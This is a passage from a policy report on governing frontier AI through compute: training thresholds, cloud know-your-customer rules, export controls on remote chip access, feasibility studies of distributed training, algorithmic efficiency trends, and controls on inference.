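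A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning calculate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep a regulator's workload fairly stable. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone trains a bigger one, and a developer couldn't be certain whether its model would be covered without knowing how much compute its rivals were using.

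### A first filter, and its alternatives

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give several reasons for using compute as a first filter. One is that outsiders can check a developer's compute figure against a cloud provider's records more easily than they can check its private safety tests. Another is that organisations that can pay for expensive training runs can also afford the paperwork. A developer can get below the threshold by using less compute, but at any given level of skill this tends to produce a weaker model.

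Hooker replies that the skill models achieve with a given amount of compute changes over time. Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, performs worse than much smaller models released a year later, including the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. By the six-operations rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small Llama took about 0.7 × 10^24. A threshold between those two figures would have covered Falcon but not the better Llama model.

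DeepSeek's V3 is a more important example. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and programming tests in January 2025. R1's release briefly cut Nvidia's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither model would have triggered the automatic duties in any of these laws.

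This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a training threshold to catch every dangerous model. It is less serious if the threshold is only a filter and the regulator has another way to reach the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. California and New York have no close equivalent to this power, and their threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Executive Order 14110 had a separate biological threshold, a thousand times lower than its general one. This was a sensible attempt to catch specialised models, but it was revoked with the rest of the order.

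Hooker also recommends an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. Such an index would track risk better than compute alone if regulators could agree on its contents. But developers would have more trouble calculating it in advance, and it would be easier to lobby over.

Revenue is simpler to measure, and a revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small companies from costs, but revenue tracks a company's size rather than the danger of its models. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $2 billion in 2025 with no product to sell. If it trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would have to report incidents but wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. New York uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in early 2027 doesn't take on the heavier duties until 2028, which is a long delay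 in this industry.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the developer as a whole, for instance once its spending on AI research passes a certain amount. A spending threshold would cover a rich start-up without revenue, and regulating the whole developer would also cover internal models and research practices that are not reflected in a model's FLOP count. The rules would still not cover a dangerous model developed cheaply by a small laboratory.

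Rules based on capability address the concern most directly. A law could apply to any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, however little compute was used to train it. But a regulator would still need an easy way to decide which of the thousands of models released each year to test. Training compute is probably the best criterion available, though it shouldn't be the only one.

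### Asking cloud providers about their customers

All these duties depend on developers reporting honestly. A cloud provider could give the regulator a second source, since it knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes applying a banking practice to cloud companies. Banks have to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Cloud companies would do the same for customers who rent enough compute to develop a frontier model, and the government would adjust this threshold as technology changes. Egan and Heim argue that this is more precise than restricting chip sales, because a cloud provider can limit a customer's compute or cut it off at any time, while a seller can't take a chip back.

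*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea into four roles for providers:

- securers, who protect models and data centres from theft and sabotage
- record keepers, who document large customers and their use of compute
- verifiers, who check whether customers' claims about their work are true
- enforcers, who restrict or cut off customers who break the rules

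Providers already do most of the first two for commercial reasons. Verification is much harder and depends partly on technical methods still under development. Enforcement is technically easy, but it gives a private company power over its customers, who may include its rivals.

In January 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule. It drew on Executive Order 14110 and on an order from the last days of Trump's first term about foreign hackers who rented American servers. Cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep their names, payment details and internet addresses, and certify their procedures every year. They would also have had to report within 15 days if a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

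Executive Order 14110's duty to report foreign customers' AI training runs would have missed some large ones. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied only to models that needed more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A foreign customer could have rented 32,000 H100s for 90 days without triggering it.

Commerce took comments until April 2024 but doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. Trump's revocation of the second order removed the basis for the AI reports. The earlier order could still support the identity checks, so a later administration could build on it.

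### Why renting a chip hasn't counted as exporting it

American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technical information. Shipping an H100 to Shanghai would require a licence, but a customer there who rents one in Malaysia only sends it data and gets results back. Because nothing the law controls goes to the user, BIS took the view that selling computing capacity isn't an export, in guidance that Latham & Watkins trace back to 2009.

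Cloud companies built their compliance procedures around that view for almost twenty years, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) points out. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would change the underlying statute to let BIS control remote access in the same way as exports, with licences and penalties, if a foreign person's use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

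The definition in the *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location. It includes access on a "negligent" basis, which gives providers a strong reason to check their customers. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* relays a CNBC report that Nvidia warned its customers about their legal exposure under the bill. The Senate version is narrower in at least its definition of cloud infrastructure services, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* leaves out too much.

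The bill hadn't passed the Senate by mid-November and will lapse unless it does before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, it isn't one of the three chip bills that lawmakers cleared for the annual defence package. But one of those three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban remote access to the most advanced chips as well as sales of them to China, at least in the version Lau and colleagues describe.

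BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence when an overseas data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule gets around the old guidance by relying on export law, which already treats a change in how someone uses a controlled item abroad as a kind of transfer. A Malaysian data centre that starts serving a large Chinese customer therefore makes such a transfer, even if nobody touches the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November.

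This may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now also says that an October 2023 rule, which barred exports "for an entity" based in China, already prohibited some rentals, and it invites companies to report their own past violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of these claims about earlier deals contestable. BIS reads the older rule as applying if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute, which may explain why Nvidia told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their services for other customers.

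The rule concerns chips abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia, since no chips have been exported. The House bill would cover that case because it depends on the user's location, not the chip's.

In practice, the November rule creates a know-your-customer duty along the supply chain. A company that sells chips to an overseas data centre has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether a Chinese company owns or controls them, and keep records of the answers. According to the National Law Review, if the data centre can't or won't explain, the seller has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. WilmerHale goes further and reads the rule as presuming that a seller in this position knows of a violation. The data centre may also have to ask about its customers' customers, because a Singaporean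 firm could rent the chips and train a model for a Chinese one.

These duties fall on different parties than those in the 2024 proposal. BIS gets information mainly when somebody applies for a licence. Outside the five countries with monthly shipment reports, companies keep most of the records unless investigators ask for them, so the rule doesn't give the government up-to-date information on who is training which models.

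### Privacy

Customer checks affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The 2024 proposal had no minimum purchase, so even a foreigner renting a small server for a website would have had to identify themselves. Providers would have had to ask Americans too, to find out who was foreign. Journalists and dissidents sometimes have good reasons not to identify themselves, and large stores of identity records are a target for thieves. Providers also feared losing foreign customers to clouds in other countries.

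Banking shows how a reporting duty can expand. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and investigators can look closely at only a small share of them. Banks face penalties for reporting too little but few for reporting too much.

Applying KYC only to very large customers, as Egan and Heim suggest, would answer much of this criticism. Renting 750 H100s for a year at the March 2026 contract price costs about $15 million. Nobody spends that much anonymously, because the provider will want a contract and probably a credit check. A rule with that threshold would cover no hobbyists and few small businesses, and would produce far fewer reports than banks file.

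Heim, Fist and colleagues also argue that providers can learn the most important facts about a job without reading a customer's code or data. Billing records show how many chip-hours a job used, and patterns in network traffic and power use can help distinguish a large training run from inference. A provider could then report the approximate size and type of a job while keeping its contents private.

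That works better for the size of a job than for its purpose. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper, but only if the customer uses the system for nothing else and never to generate new content. A data centre can meter a Chinese retailer's chips without looking inside the retailer's programs. To be sure the chips only rank products and never write text, it would have to inspect the work much more closely or trust the retailer.

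## Engineering studies of training: does it need one large site, and how much compute?

Rules on training are easiest to enforce if training a dangerous model requires a huge amount of compute at one conspicuous site. Engineers are learning to spread training runs over distant sites, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Both trends could weaken the rules, but most experiments on distributed training used models far smaller than the leading ones.

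### Why training moves so much data

The most common way to divide up a training run is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of a batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of suggested adjustments with one number for each parameter. The groups then average their gradients, adjust all the copies identically and start the next batch.

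The gradient is about as large as the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that the usual way of averaging sends roughly twice that amount over each group's connection. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 32-bit numbers, that is 80 gigabytes per step, and a step can take less than a second. Chips that hold different layers of one model also have to exchange intermediate results throughout the step.

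Links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and links between servers carry tens. A home internet connection may upload only 60 megabits a second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long one averaging step would take over such a connection for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3:

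**2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days**

The full run needs about 235,000 of these steps, so it would take around 5,000 years.

Constant synchronisation also makes a training run fragile, because one broken chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Large developers therefore have a good reason to make chips less dependent on one another, even without regulation.

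### Synchronising less often

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends that difference.
4. The sites average the differences, update the shared model and continue from the result.

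The update also uses momentum, so it carries over part of the direction of earlier updates. If the sites synchronise every 500 steps instead of every step, they communicate 500 times less often, but their copies of the model drift apart in between.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested training split across eight groups of chips, using a model of 150 million parameters. Split training did slightly better than ordinary training with the same total compute, scoring 15.02 against 15.30 on perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text. Synchronising the groups every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity 2.9% worse. The largest model in the study had only 400 million parameters.

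The original method still sent the whole model at once, so it needed a fast link for short periods. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (January 2025) cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold by sending the model in pieces, training while the data travelled, and rounding each number they sent to four bits. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, with two copies. They only simulated a model of 100 billion parameters, and estimated that it could spend 95% of its training time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second.

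In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how the loss in quality changes with model size and the number of copies. The table compares DiLoCo's prediction error with that of ordinary training, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
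| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty shrinks as models grow and rises as developers add copies. But with four copies, it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues tuned the smaller models' settings by experiment but predicted the larger models' settings.

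Small differences in prediction error can be expensive to make up. Epoch AI reads these results as showing that going from one copy to eight wastes as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. If every further eightfold increase cost the same, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as ordinary training:

**1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6**

That is a long way to extrapolate from eight copies. New methods may also reduce the penalty. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each site exchanges small parts of its model with a changing group of other sites. This limited the loss of quality as the number of copies grew.

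In Google's latest version, from April 2026, sites don't have to wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that breaks down can rejoin later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinary ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, their system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without broken chips.

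Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead compares the 88% with a weaker baseline, the 27% for ordinary training that can't drop broken chips. It also describes a more realistic test, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The announcement doesn't give the amount of training data, so outsiders can't calculate the compute used. Gemma 4 models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% with ordinary training.

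### Strangers training a model together

Google owns all the sites in its tests. Several start-ups have tried the harder task of training a model over the ordinary internet on machines that belong to many different people.

The largest such run with published details trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) let anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s join, and used work from up to 20 participants at a time. Twenty participants with the minimum eight chips each would have about as much computing capacity as 360 H100s, roughly 1% of the 32,000-chip cluster described earlier.

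The participants synchronised every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model. Each participant saved the changes it hadn't sent and added them to later updates. Each change sent took two bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a group of 4,096 changes took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, or 146 times less data. As a result, participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then synchronised in about 70 seconds.

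| Run | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster |

The percentages for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show how little time the chips lost to communication, but not how much the model learned from each FLOP. The evidence on that is only indirect. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, which had nearly twice as much training data. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons aren't fully controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B's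 better training data may have offset some loss from the training method.

Pluralis-8B is a smaller model, but most of the 330 machines that helped train it were consumer GPUs connected over the internet. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one, so no contributor held all the parameters. Over the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

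A run like this makes it less obvious who the "developer" is in laws that put duties on developers. In this case, though, a regulator could have contacted Pluralis, the company that organised the run, admitted the contributors and hosted the monitoring services.

### How far behind the frontier?

Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B took. Models released since may well have used more. Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the compute that triggers the EU's duties.

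Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. However, Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience 40B, a 2025 run by the start-up Nous Research, so the growth of decentralised runs may already be slowing.

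The harder problem is finding enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Training at that speed for 100 days would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but only about 1/25 of the compute used to train Grok 4. A network with as much invested in equipment as Bitcoin, $30 billion, might reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and it is unclear how a volunteer AI model on that scale would be funded. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

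Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than the main training run, because different machines can produce the model's trial attempts without constantly exchanging data. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way for its INTELLECT-2 model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder.

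### Ten gigawatts in 23 places

A large company can lay its own fibre between data centres instead of relying on the internet. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined whether this could go much further. It describes a hypothetical training run that would use a total of 10 gigawatts across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites. The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

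The calculation uses ordinary data parallelism, with synchronisation after every batch. The batches would be enormous, at 1.1 billion tokens each, and each would take about 4.8 seconds to process. Light in fibre would need only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending the gradients of a 72-trillion-parameter model would take most of the remaining time, even over links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. In total, each synchronisation would take about 220 milliseconds:

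**0.22 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 4.6%**

The run would therefore be at most about 5% slower than on one site. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

The study's physics and prices are fairly solid, but its batch size is more speculative because it is extrapolated from experiments with much less training data. If batches had to be a quarter as large, the sites would have to synchronise four times as often, and the slowdown could approach 20% unless the sites had faster links or kept computing while they exchanged data.

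Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses anyway, as long as they can get the power. A network of sites adds points of failure and needs permits from many authorities. A single campus can also run any future training method, including ones that need more communication.

The sites in a distributed run like this would be hard to hide. The smallest of the 23 would hold about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, or roughly 280,000 H100e, and could finish a 10^26 FLOP run on its own in about ten days at 40% utilization. Every site would show up in satellite images and be known to its electricity company, but an observer could miss that the sites were all working on the same model.

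The wording of rules therefore matters. A threshold for total training compute covers a run wherever the chips are, provided the developer reports honestly, but a threshold for the chips in one data centre, like the one in Executive Order 14110, can miss a run that uses several. The November 2026 export rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that registering clusters isn't enough by itself and recommends further safeguards.

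### The falling compute cost of a capability

Even a perfect count of training compute would become a less reliable measure of what a model can do each year. Developers find better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods, so newer models reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

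The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compares how well more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold reduction per year. Text prediction is easy to compare across a decade of models, but it is only loosely connected to skills like programming or planning an experiment.

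Epoch AI later put the results of many benchmarks on one scale and estimated that progress was around sixfold a year. This measure is closer to what regulators care about, but developers train their models with popular benchmarks in mind, which can make progress look faster than it is.

The figure of 60 comes from a quick analysis that Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025. He looked at how soon a model with much less training compute could match an earlier leading model. This measures catching up, which is easier than reaching a capability first. Some of the later models were probably trained on stronger models' answers, so someone else used part of the compute behind their abilities.

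The time a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP takes to fall to 10^25 is:

**years = log 10 ÷ log(yearly improvement)**

| Yearly improvement | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years |

The limits of training over the internet are less reassuring because the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Even if decentralised runs never got larger than Covenant-72B, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would come within their reach in 4.9 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in 3.0 years if it fell sixfold. This assumes that the trend holds over a 200-fold reduction in compute, which it may not. Some abilities may need a larger model than a run of that size can train.

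Some evidence indicates that small developers gain less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. Small-scale experiments and published results explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seemed to come from improvements that work better at larger scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A method that cuts a leading developer's compute use by 90% may therefore cut a university's by much less.

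### Who gains from efficiency?

Falling costs may not erode the lead of the richest developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that greater efficiency has two effects. An access effect lets more people train a model with a given capability. A performance effect lets everyone, including the richest developers, train a better model with the compute they already have.

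Suppose one developer can train with 10^27 FLOP and another with 10^25. If both adopt algorithms that are ten times as efficient, the smaller developer can train a model that used to need 10^26 FLOP, and the larger one can train a model that would have needed 10^28. The larger developer still has 100 times as much effective compute, and it will usually discover a new capability first.

This argument is conceptual, not a measurement, and it depends on more compute continuing to bring useful improvements. It also doesn't imply a constant lead in years. If both budgets are fixed, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's present capability after 4.2 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, and after 2.6 years if it grows sixfold. Growing budgets or keeping new methods secret could lengthen the lead. Published research, stolen models and distillation shorten it.

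The performance effect gives governments a reason to watch the largest developers closely. If these developers reach dangerous capabilities first, testing their models can give some warning before many others have them. Pilz, Heim and Brown recommend using that time to prepare defences, since the access effect will eventually put the capabilities within many people's reach.

The leader's advantage doesn't always help with that. If a model can already help someone make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous even after a richer developer builds a better one. The better model might help develop vaccines or detect an outbreak, but people still have to make and distribute the vaccines, which takes much longer than copying a model file.

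A regulator who wants a training threshold to cover only the most advanced models therefore has to raise it as training runs grow. To keep covering a particular dangerous capability, the regulator would instead have to lower it as efficiency improves, by a factor of ten every 2.1 years at the slower rate. Each reduction would bring in more small developers whose models pose little danger.

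## Feasibility studies of controlling inference

Unlike a training run, inference continues as long as anyone uses the model, and its millions of separate requests come mostly from unrelated customers. The copies of the model that answer them don't need to exchange results, so an operator can put each copy in a different building or country. The 32,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run could instead hold 4,000 independent copies of a model that fits on an eight-chip server.

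### What a chip can serve

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If an H100 runs at 10% utilization, it produces:

**989.5 × 10^12 × 10% ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 500 tokens per second**

A million H100s would produce about 500 million tokens a second, enough for 10 million users who each receive 50.

Utilization is often this low because, for each token, the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory, or 100 gigabytes at one byte each. That is too much for a single H100, but NVIDIA (2024) lists 640 gigabytes for a server with eight. Each chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second according to NVIDIA's specifications, so the server reads 26.8:

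**26.8 TB/s ÷ 100 GB = 268 readings per second**

A single user therefore gets at most 268 tokens a second, however fast the processors are. The server can produce more only by using each reading for several users' requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, describes the trade-off with a simple formula:

**time per token = the larger of (bytes of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × requests ÷ arithmetic speed)**

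For the eight-chip server, this gives:

| Requests served together | Tokens/s for each | Tokens/s in total | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 268 | 268 | 0.7% |
| 15 | 268 | 4,020 | 10% |
| 148 | 268 | 39,600 | 100% |
| 300 | 132 | 39,600 | 100% |

Adding another user doesn't slow anyone down until the server is handling about 148 requests at once. Beyond that, everyone waits longer and total output stays the same. Real servers do worse because each conversation also takes up memory and the chips have to wait for one another.

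Delays between chips also limit how fast one copy of the model can run. With Erdil's figures for these delays, a model of this size with 80 layers would write about 200 tokens a second for one user on eight H100s and 270 on 21. Using more than 21 would slow it down. A cap on the number of chips therefore restricts how many copies an operator can run much more than it restricts the speed of each. A cap on memory bandwidth, like the one in the January 2026 export rule, slows every copy.

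### More inference in place of more training

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts help most with tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* offers a rule of thumb for comparing the result with a bigger training run:

**effective training compute ≈ training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7**

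A model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses a tenth of the training compute set by the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, it would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above both the EU and American thresholds.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, expect the gains from extra inference compute to run out sooner on most tasks. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which performance usually levels off. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They warn that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure the trade-off.

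Newer results suggest that small models can improve a lot. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite a technique that enabled a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to match o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. They also report that DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Extra inference is cheap if someone needs it for only a few problems. Suppose an ordinary answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes 1,000 tokens. A thousand attempts at one problem take a million tokens, which the eight-chip server can generate in about four minutes at 10% utilization, for about $1.30 at the March 2026 contract price. A single line of reasoning of the same length would take at least an hour, because the model has to generate the tokens one after another, and would cost about $20.

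The EU's training threshold doesn't count inference compute, and neither did Executive Order 14110. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting it. They estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP of inference. Under their proposal, if a developer raised that to 10^14, the thousandfold increase would count as a hundredfold increase in training compute, and the model would be treated as a 10^26 FLOP model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because it can substitute for training.

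Such a threshold would depend on how people use a model. The same file could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, and the developer might never hear about the second. Pistillo and Villalobos note that regulators would also have to watch hundreds of smaller models, since large amounts of inference could make many of them strong at mathematics and programming. They also point out that heavy inference makes every request more expensive, so developers may not find it an attractive way to avoid regulation. This expense is a much weaker deterrent for someone with one dangerous problem to solve than for the provider of a popular chatbot.

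A lower training threshold for models trained to reason at length might work better. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests 10^24 FLOP as an example. The rule would again apply to a model rather than to its use, and a developer could know in advance whether the model was covered. But this training can take very little compute, so someone could add it to a downloaded model later.

Developers can also do the heavy inference themselves, before release. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself with a slow search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained it to predict the results of the search without searching, and repeated the process with the improved program. If something similar works for language models, the final model could be capable and need little compute to run, and limits on customers' use would come too late. The EU's count would include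 much of the developer's inference as synthetic training data, but the American counts might not.

### Which controls exist

Two papers from 2026 examine how governments and companies could control inference directly. Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September, rates 20 possible controls, drawing on academic papers and the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Rating | Controls | Examples |
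|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Counting tokens, limiting request rates, filtering answers, suspending customers |
| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof from a protected part of the hardware that a particular model ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a model produced a given answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request |

"In commercial use" means that companies sell or operate the underlying technology, often for billing or preventing abuse, not that a regulator could rely on the results. Ansari therefore also rates each control against 12 kinds of adversary, from a casual user to a government that runs models on its own machines. Thirteen of the 20 controls are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that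 operates its own servers, because nearly all need the operator's cooperation.

These ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five, but nobody checked the ratings against adversaries. The broad pattern is still convincing, since a government can switch off a filter on its own server.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more cautious about what is practicable. They study "non-model gains", improvements that come from something other than a better base model, such as more inference, better software around the model or access to secret data. They consider three ways for cloud companies to look for misuse:

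- checking customers' identities, which critics say conflicts with privacy rules
- scanning some customers' requests and answers for signs of misuse, which may be too expensive or legally difficult at the necessary scale
- looking for unusual amounts of inference, which works only if dangerous tasks need much more compute than ordinary ones

They think these methods look most promising in combination, but say that nobody has studied their commercial, technical and legal feasibility in depth. This is consistent with Ansari's finding that most of the technology exists, because a cloud company can have a working filter and still lack the legal right, or a commercial reason, to use it on every customer.

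What is practicable depends above all on who runs the model.

### Closed models served by their developer

When a developer keeps its model private and serves it over the internet, every request passes through its machines. The developer can identify the account, count the tokens, read the request, block an answer or suspend the customer. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026 lists limits of 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier of business customers and 4,000 for its highest standard tier. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can opt out.

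Controls on inference can deal with threats that counting chips would not reveal. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a cyber-espionage system around Claude Code, and Anthropic reported disrupting the campaign. The attackers were using a model on someone else's chips, so restricting their own hardware would have made little difference.

A limit on the developer's chips affects how many people it can serve and how much reasoning each person gets. The figures below assume 1,000-token answers from the same model at 10% utilization.

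| Use | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| One copy | 8 |
| One million ordinary answers a day | 24 |
| One million answers a day with 1,000 times as many tokens | about 23,400 |

Heavy inference could therefore slow the spread of a powerful new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much inference, the developer could run only 1% as many at first. The first systems able to do a person's job might cost more than employing the person, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before companies used them widely.

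A chip limit that leaves the developer eight chips can't stop it from running one copy of its model on its most important problem. Monitoring customers doesn't reveal what the developer's own staff do with the model, and a determined customer can stay below per-account limits by spreading requests over many accounts.

Governments that want to require filtering would have to specify which kind they mean. Amazon sells an adjustable filter, while Anthropic applies its own policy on its servers. Google lets customers choose how strictly to block several types of content, and OpenAI offers a separate checking service that a customer's software has to call. A law that required only "output filtering" could cover all four, although they protect against different things.

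### Models hosted by a cloud

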